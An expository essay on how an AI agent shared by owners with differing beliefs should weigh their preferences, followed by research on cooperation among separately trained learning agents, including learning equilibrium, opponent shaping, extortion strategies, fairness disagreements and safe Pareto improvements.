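A designer who wants the robot to ignore spurious agreement has to accept a trade-off. *Bayesian social aggregation with almost-objective uncertainty* (2022) recounts Mongin's 1995 proof that Harsanyi's theorem fails when beliefs differ. Suppose the robot must have one set of beliefs and one utility function, like any ordinary expected-utility maximiser, and must also adopt every preference its owners share. No robot can meet both requirements on a strong reading of "shared preference". On a weak reading, the robot has to copy one owner's beliefs or one owner's utility function.

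Critch and Russell's robot avoids this result because it has no single set of beliefs about the world. Mongin reports that most writers on the problem would instead keep a single coherent set of beliefs and give up the rule that shared preferences always count.

Gilboa and colleagues found a way to give up only part of that rule. They require society to respect unanimity only about options whose chances everyone agrees on, such as a toss of a coin that everyone thinks is fair. Under some technical conditions, this holds exactly when society's beliefs and utility are both weighted sums of the individuals':

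P₀ = v₁P₁ + v₂P₂ and U₀ = w₁U₁ + w₂U₂, where v₁ + v₂ = 1.

The belief weights v and the utility weights w are separate. With equal weights of both kinds, the robot assigns red and green equal probability. The bet then scores 15 and splitting the cake scores 20, so the robot splits it.

This robot still learns which owner predicts better, but it does not give that owner's goals more weight as a result. When it updates P₀ by Bayes' rule, v₁ and v₂ change by the same factors as the priorities do in bet-settling, while w₁ and w₂ do not change. On the frozen lake, eight successful moves would make the robot more confident that the ice was not slippery, but would not increase the weight it gives to the goal of the owner who believed this.

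Many people would find that division more natural. But if asked in advance, Alice and Bob would both vote for the other robot, because each expects it to be worth 27 instead of 20. That 7-point difference may matter if the purpose is to persuade rivals to share a machine.

Averaging beliefs can also go wrong when the owners agree. In another of Mongin's examples, two people each draw a ball from an urn, put it back and tell nobody what they saw. One ball in ten is white. Someone who draws a white ball thinks there is only a 10% chance that the total number of white balls drawn is even, because the other person would also have to draw white. If both report 10%, the average is 10%. But only someone who drew white would report 10%, so an observer who knows the set-up can infer that both drew white and the total is certainly even. The two people would have worked this out too if they had heard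 each other's reports. Critch and Russell's assumption that the owners have common knowledge of each other's beliefs therefore rules out this problem, but a robot that collects beliefs in private would face it.

Another reviewer of Desai and colleagues' paper pointed out that owners may not have precise probabilities to report. Allowing imprecise probabilities doesn't remove the conflict between shared preferences and coherent choice. *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions* (2025) proves that when people each hold a set of probabilities instead of a single one, a variant of the Pareto principle can conflict with respect for their tastes, even if everyone holds the same set.

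Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler (2013) propose a smaller revision of the Pareto criterion in *No-Betting-Pareto Dominance*. Under their test, a change is an improvement only if everyone it affects prefers it given their own beliefs, and they would all still prefer it under some single belief, which nobody needs to hold.

One of their examples is a start-up that will make 10 million dollars if it succeeds and lose its initial 1 million if it fails. Agnes, the founder, is 90% sure of success but unwilling to risk her own money. Barry, an investor, thinks the chance is 30%, and puts up the million in return for half the profit. He expects to gain 0.3 × 5 − 0.7 × 1 = 0.8 million. The deal passes the test because both would still want it if Agnes shared Barry's lower estimate.

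The cake bet fails this test because, if both owners gave red the same probability q, Alice would prefer the bet to splitting only if q were above two thirds, and Bob only if q were below one third. The result changes if red icing makes Bob ill and green icing makes Alice ill, and neither gets anything from a cake they can't eat. Giving red cakes to Alice and green ones to Bob is then worth 30q to her and 30(1 − q) to him, while splitting is worth 20q and 20(1 − q). Both prefer this policy to splitting at any q between 0 and 1, so it passes the test. A robot that followed the test could therefore still use the colour to decide who gets the cake, as long as the colour mattered to the owners for some reason other than the bet.

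The test deliberately ranks neither the bet nor splitting the cake above the other. It doesn't rank splitting higher because both owners prefer the bet. *A Welfare Criterion for Models with Distorted Beliefs* (Brunnermeier, Simsek and Xiong, 2014) goes further and condemns some bets outright. It gives the example of the economists Joe Stiglitz and Bob Wilson, who disagreed about the filling of a pillow. Each was 90% sure of being right, so they bet 100 dollars. They had to cut the pillow open to find out, and they agreed that the winner would pay 50 dollars to replace it. Each expected to make 0.9 × 50 − 0.1 × 100 = 35 dollars, even though together they were certain to lose a pillow.

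Their criterion calls an arrangement inefficient if, for every belief in the range between the parties' own, some alternative would be better for one party and no worse for the other. The cake bet is inefficient in this sense:

- At Alice's 90% chance of red, the bet is worth 27 to her and 3 to Bob. If the robot ignored the colour, gave Alice the whole cake with probability 0.8 and otherwise split it, they would get 28 and 4.
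- At even odds, the bet is worth 15 to each, and splitting is worth 20.
- At Bob's 10% chance of red, the first comparison holds with the names reversed.

This verdict depends on being sure that at least one party's beliefs are distorted. Otherwise, Alice can fairly object to having her choices judged by odds she thinks are wrong.

### Why the owners still disagree

Owners who came to agree about the facts would have nothing to bet on. Aumann (1976) proved in *Agreeing to Disagree* that two people with the same prior must agree on the probability of an event if their current probabilities for it are common knowledge.

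To prove this, let C be everything that is common knowledge between Alice and Bob. Alice may have seen any of several things consistent with C, but her probability for the event would be q₁ in every case, since otherwise it would not be common knowledge. Averaging over those cases shows that the shared prior, given C, also assigns the event probability q₁. The same reasoning for Bob shows that this probability is also q₂, so q₁ and q₂ are equal.

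Aumann illustrates this with a coin of unknown bias. Two people start out thinking every bias equally likely, and each privately sees one toss. If one sees heads and the other sees tails, the first gives the next toss a 2/3 chance of heads and the second gives it 1/3. Once they tell each other these numbers, each can work out what the other saw, and both move to 1/2.

It matters a great deal whether the people sharing a robot compare their evidence before it settles a bet between them. Suppose Alice has seen two heads and Bob two tails, so their probabilities for heads are 3/4 and 1/4. A cake that goes to Alice on heads and to Bob on tails is worth 0.75 × 30 = 22.5 to each, so both prefer this bet to splitting the cake. If they first compare what they have seen, both put the chance of heads at 1/2, the bet is worth only 15 to each, and they split the cake. A robot that settled their bet before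 they talked would be exploiting ignorance that a short conversation could have removed.

Critch and Russell's common-knowledge assumption excludes such cases. In a footnote, they say the owners need only have reached a "persistent disagreement" that the agent can't mediate, but they don't say how the owners would reach it.

Whether the bet is then worth settling depends on why the disagreement has lasted. Brunnermeier and colleagues list three possible sources of different beliefs: different information, different priors and biased updating. If the owners have different information, they should share it first. If they have different priors, neither can show that the other has made a mistake, and judging the policy by each owner's own beliefs is at least defensible. Biased updating is the worst case for the framework, since overconfident owners would place large bets that neither would want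 after correcting the error. Brunnermeier and colleagues regard biased updating as a key source of disagreement in financial markets.

Aumann thought that the evidence from ordinary life was inconclusive about whether people's priors differ. People who respect each other's opinions do disagree "heartily" about probabilities, which suggests that their priors differ. But they may also disagree because each suspects the other of a systematic bias. Alice, Bob and their robot can't easily tell which explanation applies to Alice and Bob's disagreement.

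### What an owner gains by lying

Alice can gain a little by lying when she is 90% sure of red, and much more when she is less sure. Suppose the starting weights are equal and Bob reports a 10% chance of red. Alice believes the chance is 60%, but the robot must rely on her report. The table shows what the robot does for each report she could make. Alice's expected utility uses her actual belief of 60%, and Bob's uses his 10%.

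| Chance of red that Alice reports | Red cake | Green cake | Alice expects | Bob expects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| below 5% | all to Bob | split | 8 | 21 |
| 5% to 20% | split | split | 20 | 20 |
| 20% to 55% | all to Alice | split | 26 | 18 |
| above 55% | all to Alice | all to Bob | 18 | 27 |

If Alice tells the truth, her weight after a green cake is 0.4/(0.4 + 0.9), or about 31%. That is below one third, so Bob gets the whole cake. If she reports a 50% chance of green, her weight is 0.5/(0.5 + 0.9), or about 36%, and the robot splits the cake. She gets all of a red cake either way, so the lie raises her expected utility from 18 to 26.

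If Alice is honest, she also does worse than she would with a robot that always split the cake, which would give her 20. Equal starting weights here commit her to a bet she would rather not make, even though they sound neutral.

The table shows that the framework leaves a motive to lie, contrary to what a reviewer of Desai and colleagues' paper expected. An accurate forecast increases a person's weight, but weight is useful only when it changes what the robot does. Alice has more weight than she needs when the cake is red, so she lies to give up some of it in that case and keep a little more when the cake is green.

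The outcome is worse when both owners lie. The original pair are 90% sure of opposite colours and would each get 27 if both were honest. If Alice instead reports a 45% chance of red and Bob reports 55%, the weights barely move and the robot always splits the cake. Neither can do better by changing only their own report, so this is a Nash equilibrium. Each owner gets 20, the same as they would get from the fixed-weight robot that bet-settling was supposed to improve on.

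A simpler procedure avoids the problem in this case. The robot could offer both owners the bet and split the cake unless both accept. Alice then has no reason to lie. Whatever Bob does, she should accept if she thinks the chance of red is above two thirds and refuse otherwise. The original pair would both accept and get 27.

But this procedure misses other gains. When Alice's belief is 60%, she refuses, and each owner gets 20. Both would have preferred a smaller bet. If the cake is red, Alice gets all of it. If it is green, the robot gives all of it to Bob with probability one quarter and otherwise splits it. By their own beliefs, this bet is worth 24 to Alice and 20.25 to Bob. The robot could find such a bet only by asking for their probabilities, which would again give them a reason to lie.

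Economists know this tension well, and Critch and Russell list two of the main works on it as related research. Roger Myerson's 1979 article on bargaining considers only agreements under which each party does best to be honest if the others are. In 1983, Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite applied that restriction to a buyer and a seller who each know privately what an object is worth to them. They showed that if the possible values overlap, no voluntary, unsubsidised arrangement can both meet that restriction and guarantee a sale whenever the buyer values the object more. When each value is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, even the best arrangement misses every sale in which the buyer's value exceeds the seller's by less than 0.25.

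Their theorem concerns hidden values, not hidden beliefs, so it doesn't apply directly to the shared robot, but the cake example suggests that something similar is true there. Critch and Russell avoid the issue by assuming that the owners have no secrets. A NeurIPS reviewer called that assumption impractical, since owners may be unwilling or unable to state their beliefs precisely enough.

### The same rule in economics

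Economists had derived a very similar rule by asking how people should share an uncertain income. Let cⱼ(s) be what person j consumes in state s, and uⱼ′ the person's marginal utility, meaning the value of a little more consumption. An efficient division maximises a weighted sum of expected utilities, each computed with that person's own beliefs. As long as both consume something, this requires, in every state,

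w₁P₁(s)u₁′(c₁(s)) = w₂P₂(s)u₂′(c₂(s)).

The products wⱼPⱼ(s) are the shifting priorities of negotiable reinforcement learning. If Alice and Bob could cut the cake anywhere and had logarithmic utility, marginal utility would be 1/c, and Alice's share of the cake would equal her updated weight. With equal starting weights and the original beliefs, she would get 90% of a red cake and 10% of a green one. If the owners agreed about the probabilities, the colour would not affect their shares. Economists call this full insurance. Gilboa and colleagues illustrate the same contrast with two traders and two states, where efficient trade leads to full insurance if the traders' beliefs match and away from it if they don't.

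In 1968, Robert Wilson, the economist in the pillow story, analysed efficient sharing among members of a syndicate with different beliefs. In 2006, Lawrence Blume and David Easley found that if total income is bounded and everyone is equally patient, the bet-settling in an efficient allocation eventually drives the consumption of people with persistently less accurate beliefs towards zero. Brunnermeier and colleagues trace doubts about such allocations to general-equilibrium theorists who, from the late 1960s, noticed that the allocations share risk imperfectly and began to separate efficiency before the facts are known from efficiency afterwards.

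Neither Critch and Russell nor Desai and colleagues cite this work on different beliefs, and the NeurIPS reviewers praised the paper's originality. But the principle that efficient contracts reward better forecasters was not new. The papers extend it to a machine that acts over many steps, observes only part of the world, and influences what it will observe next. The connection is useful because economists have also studied what happens when the parties to such contracts can leave.

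### An owner who wants to leave

When the robot sees a red cake, Bob learns that he is about to get nothing. Critch and Russell note that their contracts help only if the owners are still willing to honour them after the bets are settled.

The economic models concern people who insure each other without a court to enforce their promises. In Kocherlakota (1993), *Efficient Bilateral Risk Sharing without Commitment*, two people have a combined income of 1 in every period, split randomly between them. Whoever is lucky can share, or keep their whole income and live without insurance from then on. An arrangement can last only if staying is at least as good as quitting for both people in every period.

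In one of Kocherlakota's examples, each person is equally likely to receive all the income or none of it, utility is the square root of consumption, and next period counts for half as much as this one. Sharing equally for ever is worth √0.5/(1 − 0.5), or about 1.41. Someone who receives all the income and stops sharing gets 1 now and an uninsured future worth 0.5, for a total of 1.5, so they would not keep sharing equally. They would if next period counted for at least about 59% as much as this one. More generally, Kocherlakota (1996), in *Implications of Efficient Risk Sharing without Commitment*, finds that efficient arrangements eventually share risk fully if people are patient enough, and otherwise never do.

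*Informal Insurance Arrangements with Limited Commitment* (Ligon, Thomas and Worrall, 2002) derives the efficient arrangement between two households when either can quit. Their relative weight stays constant while both are willing to remain. When one would otherwise leave, its weight rises by just enough to keep it, and the new weight carries over to later periods. On data from three Indian villages, the model explained how households' consumption responded to changes in income much better than a model of full insurance did. It was less successful at explaining the differences in average consumption between richer and poorer households.

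The same idea applies to the cake. Suppose either owner can cancel the arrangement after seeing the colour, and would then get 10. If the cake is red, bet-settling would raise Alice's weight to 0.9 and give her the whole cake, so Bob would cancel. To prevent this, the robot can raise Alice's weight only to two thirds, where giving her the whole cake ties with splitting it, and toss a fair coin to choose between the two. Bob then expects 10, so he has no reason to cancel if he must decide before the toss, and Alice expects 25. If the robot does the same for Bob when the cake is green, each owner's expected value before seeing the colour is 0.9 × 25 + 0.1 × 10 = 23.5.

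More generally, if cancelling is worth x, where x is at most 20, each owner expects 27 − 0.35x. Better opportunities to leave therefore make both owners worse off at the start, and at x = 20 the gain from betting disappears.

In the villages, a household that is lucky this year will probably need help in some later year, which gives it a reason to stay. Bet-settling has no such cycle, because evidence against an owner's beliefs tends to accumulate. The losing owner may still stay for a while, because they trust their beliefs and so expect the next observation to raise their weight on average. Before Alice sees the cake, for example, she expects her weight to go from 0.5 to 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. This is how the principal on the frozen lake who expected slips could stay optimistic for so long. An owner whose weight has fallen to zero can no longer expect it to rise.

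Renegotiation by mutual consent is less of a threat than one owner acting alone. As long as both owners keep some weight, the robot's plan remains Pareto-optimal by their updated beliefs, so they would never both welcome a change. But one owner could still withdraw, switch the robot off or build a rival. A robot that neither owner could alter would remove some of these options but also prevent them from correcting its mistakes. Critch and Russell's model leaves out such interventions, since the owners do nothing after choosing the policy.

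## Cooperation between separately trained learners

An owner who stops sharing a robot, or never agrees to share one, can deploy their own. A definition of cooperation for this case has to describe a pair of learners that both owners would choose, each owner knowing the other's choice.

A robot needs to do more than cooperate with copies of itself. Suppose Alice's robot always cleans the kitchen when its partner is a copy. If Bob could do better by deploying a robot that never cleans, he probably will, and Alice will regret her choice.

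### Learning equilibrium

Clifton and Riché, in *Towards Cooperative Learning Equilibrium in Reinforcement Learning*, apply the idea of Nash equilibrium to the owners' choice of learning algorithms. A learning algorithm σ is a rule that takes everything observed so far and returns the policy the agent will use next. Let Vᵢ(σ₁, σ₂) be the average reward per step that owner i's agent earns in the long run. The pair (σ₁, σ₂) is a **learning equilibrium** if, for all other algorithms σ₁′ and σ₂′,

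V₁(σ₁′, σ₂) ≤ V₁(σ₁, σ₂) and V₂(σ₁, σ₂′) ≤ V₂(σ₁, σ₂).

Ronen Brafman and Moshe Tennenholtz introduced the concept in 2003 for agents that can work out a cooperative policy before they act. Clifton and Riché want it to cover agents that begin in an unknown environment and learn about it as they act.

A learning equilibrium can still produce a bad outcome. In the prisoner's dilemma, two algorithms that always defect form a learning equilibrium, since no algorithm does better against constant defection. Clifton and Riché therefore also require the payoffs to maximise a welfare function. They leave the choice of function to the principals, who would ideally agree on one before deploying their algorithms. In their own experiments, they use the sum of payoffs.

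They also want punishment to be mild. Two agents that follow grim trigger have no reason to defect, but a single mistake ends their cooperation forever, and agents that are still learning make many mistakes.

### Blocks of cooperation and punishment

Their construction divides time into blocks. In each block, an agent spends some steps learning a policy and the remaining steps using it.

1. If the other agent cooperated throughout the previous block, the agent learns the pair of policies with the highest welfare and follows its own part.
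2. If the other agent defected at any point in the previous block, the agent learns a policy that keeps the other's payoff low and follows that.
3. After one block of punishment, the agent goes back to cooperating.

Here "defected" means departing from what the agreed algorithm would have done. The agents must be able to check for this at every step, an assumption Clifton and Riché call **perfect policy monitoring**. They also assume that learning takes up a shrinking share of the time, that a punished agent does worse than it would under cooperation, whatever it does, and that the environment is ergodic, which roughly means that no action has permanent consequences. They consider this last assumption unrealistic, and perhaps the most important obstacle to using their framework in the real world.

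Under these assumptions, they argue that the two algorithms form a learning equilibrium and converge to a policy pair that at least locally maximizes the welfare function. If an agent is punished in a fraction D of its blocks, its long-run average payoff falls by D × (cooperative payoff − punishment payoff).

This calculation leaves out what a defector gains before the punishment starts. With the payoffs used earlier for the kitchen, an agent that defects in every cooperative block alternates between getting 3 in that block and 1 in the next. If the blocks are equally long, it averages 2, the same as it would get by cooperating. If exploiting a cooperator gave 3.5, it would average 2.25, so defecting would be worthwhile. Two blocks of punishment per defection would bring the average down to (3.5 + 1 + 1)/3, or about 1.83. The length of the punishment therefore has to depend on how much an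 agent gains by exploiting a cooperator.

### Recognising a defector from its actions

An agent can usually see what another agent does but not the algorithm behind it. Clifton and Riché built L-TFT ("learning tit-for-tat") for this case. It compares two explanations of its partner's recent actions: the policy that the cooperative algorithm would have produced by now, and the policy that fits the actions best. L-TFT draws 50 random samples from the partner's last 200 actions and measures how well each policy predicts them. If the cooperative policy does worse in about 95% of the samples, L-TFT punishes the partner.

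In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, two L-TFT agents learned to cooperate. When an L-TFT agent was paired with an ordinary learner that optimised only its own reward, it detected the difference and punished the other learner, and both ended up defecting.

The second test was the Coin Game, in which a red and a blue player move around a grid collecting red and blue coins. A player gains 1 for any coin it collects and loses 2 for each coin of its own colour that the other player collects. Two L-TFT agents learned to collect only coins of their own colour, but two ordinary learners did not. Against an ordinary learner, L-TFT kept its opponent's payoff below what L-TFT agents earn against each other, but its own payoff was also very low.

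The detection method can mistake a cooperating partner for a defector, because there are often several equally good routes to a coin and the partner may take an unexpected one. Clifton and Riché had to keep the policies fairly random to avoid these false alarms, and they report a good deal of tuning. Their agents also knew each other's reward functions, which gives owners a reason to misreport them. The experiments paired L-TFT with only one kind of rival, but a learning equilibrium has to hold against every algorithm an owner might deploy.

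### Steering how another agent learns

L-TFT punishes by design. In **opponent shaping**, an agent works out for itself how its behaviour will change what the other agent learns. The Cooperative AI Foundation illustrates this with two concert-goers. If Bob's robot always buys Stravinsky tickets, Alice's robot never experiences a Bach concert in company. It learns only that Bach brings no reward and Stravinsky brings some, so it switches to Stravinsky. Bob's robot has chosen the best response to the learning algorithm of Alice's robot rather than to its current policy.

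The best-known early method is LOLA (Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness), which Jakob Foerster and colleagues published in 2018. *Proximal Learning With Opponent-Learning Awareness* (2022) explains that an ordinary learner adjusts its parameters θ₁ to improve its payoff V₁(θ₁, θ₂) against the opponent's current parameters θ₂. A LOLA learner instead improves V₁(θ₁, θ₂ + Δθ₂), where Δθ₂ is the opponent's next learning step. Because that step depends on θ₁, the LOLA learner can try to influence it.

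The kitchen shows how this works. Cleaning costs a robot's owner 1 and gives the other owner 2. Suppose Bob's robot cleans with probability y each day. Alice's robot cleans with probability a if Bob's cleaned the day before, and with probability b if it did not. In the long run, their average daily payoffs are

- Alice: 1 − [ay + b(1 − y)] + 2y
- Bob: 1 − y + 2[ay + b(1 − y)]

Bob's payoff changes by 2(a − b) − 1 for each unit of y, so his robot learns to clean more if a exceeds b by more than one half. An ordinary learner in Alice's place would ignore this and reduce both a and b, because cleaning lowers her payoff by 1.

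Suppose a, b and y all start at one half, and let η be the size of Bob's learning step. A small increase in a directly lowers Alice's payoff by half the increase. But it also raises Bob's next y by 2η times the increase, and each unit of y adds 2 to her payoff, so she gains 4η times the increase. LOLA therefore increases a if η is above one eighth. It reduces b whatever the value of η, because cleaning after Bob's robot has been idle lowers Alice's payoff and teaches his robot to stay idle. Her robot therefore moves towards tit-for-tat, which is what LOLA agents learned in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. In a single round, her robot could not influence what Bob's robot learns, because defection would be better for Bob by 1 whatever her robot did.

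According to *Reciprocal Reward Influence Encourages Cooperation From Self-Interested Agents* (2024), LOLA and similar methods had worked only with full access to the opponent's parameters or gradients, and a version that had to estimate them did much worse. *LOQA* (2024) instead uses estimates of how much the opponent values each action, and also learns something like tit-for-tat. A later method, Advantage Alignment, can handle more than two agents. *Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping* (2026) draws on this method and gives its formula. Under this formula, an agent puts extra weight on actions that benefit the others when its recent results have been better than expected, and on actions that harm them when its results have been worse.

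### From extortion to cooperation

An agent that can shape its opponent may use this ability to exploit it. Suppose Alice's robot sets a to 0.6 and b to 0. Bob's robot then gains 0.2 for each unit of y, so it learns to clean every day, while Alice's robot cleans on only 60% of days. Alice gets 2.4, which is more than she would get under mutual cooperation, and Bob gets 1.2, which is slightly more than he would get under mutual defection. Game theorists call such a strategy **extortion**.

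Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients*, found that agents trained to shape ordinary learners extort them. When two extorters then trained against each other, they became cooperative. The reason may be the same as in the kitchen example. If both robots return 60% of the other's cleaning, cooperation dies out and each owner is left with 1. But a robot's owner loses 1 from a day of cleaning and gains 2 × 0.6 = 1.2 the next day, so each robot has a reason to clean more than it does.

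Learning-aware agents cooperated when they trained with both ordinary learners and one another, but never escaped mutual defection when they trained only with one another. Meulemans and colleagues use this result to explain LOLA's success. A LOLA agent that looks only a few learning steps ahead is in effect responding to an opponent much like itself, so it cooperates. If it looks many steps ahead, it is in effect responding to an imagined ordinary learner, so it learns to extort, and two such agents do badly together.

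The method also worked in a two-player version of Clean Up, the river-cleaning game. Learning-aware agents shared the cleaning more evenly than agents trained by earlier methods. They also "zapped" each other less, which left both more time to harvest.

*Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues, 2026) simplified the method. Its agents use sequence models, the type of network behind language models, which can adapt to a partner within a single episode without changing their weights. Each agent played half its episodes against another learner and half against a fixed strategy chosen at random, and had to work out from 100 rounds of play what kind of partner it had. These agents learned to cooperate, but agents that trained only with each other, or were told who their partner was, ended up defecting.

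To check the mechanism, Weis and colleagues froze the weights of an adaptive agent and trained a new agent against it. The new agent learned to extort the frozen one, and two agents that had learned extortion became cooperative when they trained together. Because a new agent can learn to extort a frozen one, Alice may do best to send an extorter if Bob deploys an adaptive robot whose weights no longer change. Two robots that cooperate after training therefore need not be a learning equilibrium.

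Cooperation between agents that keep learning can also break down by accident. *The Price of Paranoia* (Ganguly, Jonnalagadda and colleagues, 2026) studies this in the stag hunt. With payoffs of 4 each for a shared stag and 2 for a hare, as before, hunting stag is worthwhile only if the partner does so at least half the time. A partner that is still exploring will sometimes hunt hare at random. An agent that mistakes this for a change in strategy hunts stag less often, the partner responds in kind, and both can end up hunting hare permanently.

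Making the agents more risk-averse makes cooperation less likely, because hunting stag is the risky choice. Ganguly and colleagues instead make the agent learn more slowly from a partner it finds hard to predict. They multiply each update by 1/(1 + βp(1 − p)), where p is the estimated chance that the partner hunts stag and β sets how cautious the agent is. At β = 4, a partner who hunts stag half the time halves the update, while a partner who hunts stag 95% of the time reduces it by only about 16%. Agents with this rule kept cooperating almost all the time under noise that made cooperation between ordinary learners collapse, but the rule also failed when partners changed extremely fast.

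### Two cooperators with different ideas of fairness

Stastny and colleagues studied how cooperative algorithms behave in games where people could reasonably disagree about what cooperation means, which nobody disputes in the prisoner's dilemma or the stag hunt. They used four environments: two social dilemmas (the repeated prisoner's dilemma and the Coin Game) and two bargaining problems (a repeated version of the concert game and a modified Coin Game).

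In the modified Coin Game, two coins appear at a time. The players can collect a "cooperation coin" only by stepping on it together, and only the player of the matching colour can collect a "disagreement coin". The total reward is highest if they always choose the cooperation coins, but one player then gains more than the other. The rewards are more equal if the player who gains less sometimes takes a disagreement coin.

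The researchers trained agents with LOLA and with amTFT(w), their variant of an algorithm by Adam Lerer and Alexander Peysakhovich. An amTFT(w) agent learns a policy that maximises a welfare function w and a punishment policy, which it switches to when it detects a defection. The researchers set w to either the sum of the payoffs or an inequity-averse function, which subtracts a penalty for any gap between the players' recent rewards.

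The agents were then tested in **self-play**, where each agent plays with the partner it trained with, and in **cross-play**, where it plays with an agent from a separate training run, much as one company's negotiating agent might have to deal with another's.

Scoring the results is awkward, because any single welfare function would favour one side of the dispute. Stastny and colleagues let W be the set of welfare functions in use and d the outcome when cooperation fails, and gave each pair of policies π the score

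max over w in W of [w(π) − w(d)] / [highest possible w − w(d)].

For example, suppose the two functions in the concert game are the sum of the payoffs and that sum minus the gap between them. If both robots choose Bach, the payoffs are (4, 1), which have the highest possible sum, 5, so the score is 1. If both choose Stravinsky, the payoffs are (2, 2), which have the highest possible sum minus gap, 4, so the score is also 1. Going to different concerts scores 0. If each robot tosses its own coin, the average payoffs are (1.5, 0.75) and the score is 2.25/5 = 0.45.

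In the two social dilemmas, agents from different training runs generally cooperated. In the two bargaining problems, cross-play scores were slightly lower than self-play scores when the agents had the same welfare function, and much lower when they had different ones. LOLA has no explicit welfare function, but some pairs of LOLA agents settled on Bach and others on Stravinsky, and agents from pairs that had settled differently also failed to coordinate.

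### Why a difference over fairness is not defection

An amTFT(w) agent can only cooperate with its partner or punish it. In the modified Coin Game, agents sometimes classified a partner's attempt to follow another impartial welfare function as defection and punished it.

Punishing a defector removes the gain from defecting, but a partner with a different idea of fairness may not be seeking that gain. If its owner has fixed its welfare function, it will not learn to give in, and it may well treat the punishment as a defection and retaliate. Stastny and colleagues prove that, in a class of repeated games, there are pairs of policies that each maximise a welfare function in equilibrium but eventually lead to endless mutual punishment if each player follows its policy from a different pair. Once that punishment begins, neither player gets more than the lowest payoff the other can force on it.

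Their remedy is an agent, amTFT(W), that accepts a set of welfare functions. It begins with one function from the set and picks again at random if its partner seems to be following a different one. It punishes its partner only if a disagreement about fairness can't explain the partner's behavior. In the concert game, these agents failed to coordinate only when their sets had no function in common.

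The table gives the scores for the modified Coin Game. The rows show which functions the first player accepts, and the columns show which the second accepts.

| | Sum only | Inequity-averse only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Sum only** | 0.82 | 0.12 | 0.69 |
| **Inequity-averse only** | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| **Both** | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.91 |

Only one of the two mismatched pairings fails, scoring 0.12 compared with 0.92 for the other. Its score rises to 0.69 if the second player accepts both functions, and to 0.91 if the first does. The two pairings probably differ because the players have different roles. A player who gains less from the cooperation coins and cares about equality will take some disagreement coins, which a partner that maximises the sum treats as defection and punishes. With the functions swapped, the player who gains less doesn't try to take more, so its partner has no reason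 to punish it.

The remedy works only if a designer lists the welfare functions in advance. The agents also need a correct model of each other's rewards to tell whether another agent is defecting or following a different principle. Stastny and colleagues suggest that future agents might instead discuss the principles, for example by debating the axioms behind each bargaining rule.

### The price of being flexible

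An agent that accepts several welfare functions can be exploited by one that accepts only its favourite. Suppose Alice's robot prefers the sum, and so Bach, while Bob's prefers equality, and so Stravinsky. Each owner can make their robot insist on its preference or accept either. If both are flexible, they pick at random until they match, so they are equally likely to settle on each concert. Leaving aside the first few mismatches, the owners' expected payoffs are:

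| | Bob's robot insists | Bob's robot is flexible |
|---|---|---|
| **Alice's robot insists** | 0, 0 | 4, 1 |
| **Alice's robot is flexible** | 2, 2 | 3, 1.5 |

This is a game of chicken. Each owner does better with an insistent robot if the other's is flexible, and with a flexible robot if the other's is insistent. The owners now disagree about the choice of robots instead of the choice of concert.

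Stastny and colleagues show that no design removes this problem entirely. Suppose that one pair of policies enforces "always Bach" in equilibrium and another enforces "always Stravinsky", and that Alice's robot uses its policy from the Bach pair while Bob's uses its policy from the Stravinsky pair. Alice can't get more than the 2 she gets from "always Stravinsky". If she did, she would gain by switching to the same policy in the Stravinsky pair, which would then not be an equilibrium. By the same reasoning, Bob can't get more than the 1 he gets from "always Bach". The best the two robots can do is therefore (2, 1), for instance by hearing each composer a third of the time and going to separate concerts for the rest. A robot that does better than this with stubborn partners can't be in equilibrium, so somebody can profit from exploiting it.

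### Gaining without agreeing on what is fair

Owners who can't settle such a dispute may still be able to make the failure less harmful. One way is a safe Pareto improvement, a replacement game that leaves nobody worse off however the agents would have played the original. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) develops the idea with an example in which two countries, Aliceland and Bobbesia, both want an oil-rich desert. Each sends a representative, who can demand the desert or refrain, with or without an army. Bringing an army is always better for a country than not bringing one, so both do.

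| | Bobbesia demands | Bobbesia refrains |
|---|---|---|
| **Aliceland demands** | −5, −5 | 2, 0 |
| **Aliceland refrains** | 0, 2 | 1, 1 |

If both countries demand the desert, they go to war. If neither had an army, the payoffs would be the same, except that each country would get 1 if both demanded the desert.

The countries could instruct their representatives to leave the armies at home but to treat a clash of demands as if it were worth −5. The representatives then face the same table as before, so they should make the same choices. If they would have split the desert, or one would have backed down, that still happens. If they would have gone to war, they now clash without armies, and each country gets 1 instead of −5. Neither country has to predict how the bargaining will go or agree on how it should go.

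The false value of −5 is necessary because, if the representatives knew that a clash was harmless, both would demand the desert, and a country that would otherwise have received 2 would get only 1. Each country also has to make its instruction conditional on the other's, because if only one country left its army at home, it could lose everything.

Oesterheld and Conitzer assume that the representatives never choose an action when another is strictly better whatever the opponent does, and that they play games with the same structure in the same way. The second assumption is plausible for a program that receives two payoff tables that differ only in their labels, but less certain for an agent that knows why its owner changed the labels.

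The desert has a convenient feature that many games lack, namely a second set of actions that makes conflict harmless. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, make do without it by having the agents play a "token game", in which they only write down their moves and their owners have committed in advance to what each pair of moves will lead to. In one of their examples, two drivers play chicken:

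| | Dare | Swerve |
|---|---|---|
| **Dare** | −9, −9 | 5, 1 |
| **Swerve** | 1, 5 | 3, 3 |

Every outcome except the crash has a total of 6. The owners can agree that if both agents write "dare", the owners will avoid the crash, take one of the other outcomes, and pay 24 to an outside investor. This leaves each owner with −9, just as a crash would, so the agents have no reason to play differently.

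The owners profit by selling the investor this promise beforehand. In the equilibrium where each agent dares one time in six, both dare one time in 36, so the promise is worth 24/36, or two thirds of a point. If the investor pays that much, the owners' expected total rises from 5⅓ to 6, the highest total possible in the game. The scheme assumes that the owners can transfer utility freely, like money without a budget limit, and that the investor cannot influence the agents, although the investor would gain from a clash.

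Sauerberg and Oesterheld also searched for safe improvements in random two-player games, testing 50,000 games of each size from three to nine actions per player. Allowing the owners to pay each other made improvements more common and larger. But a game often has several safe improvements, and the owners may disagree about which to adopt. Payments generally made this bargaining problem harder, since they let the owners divide the gains in more ways.

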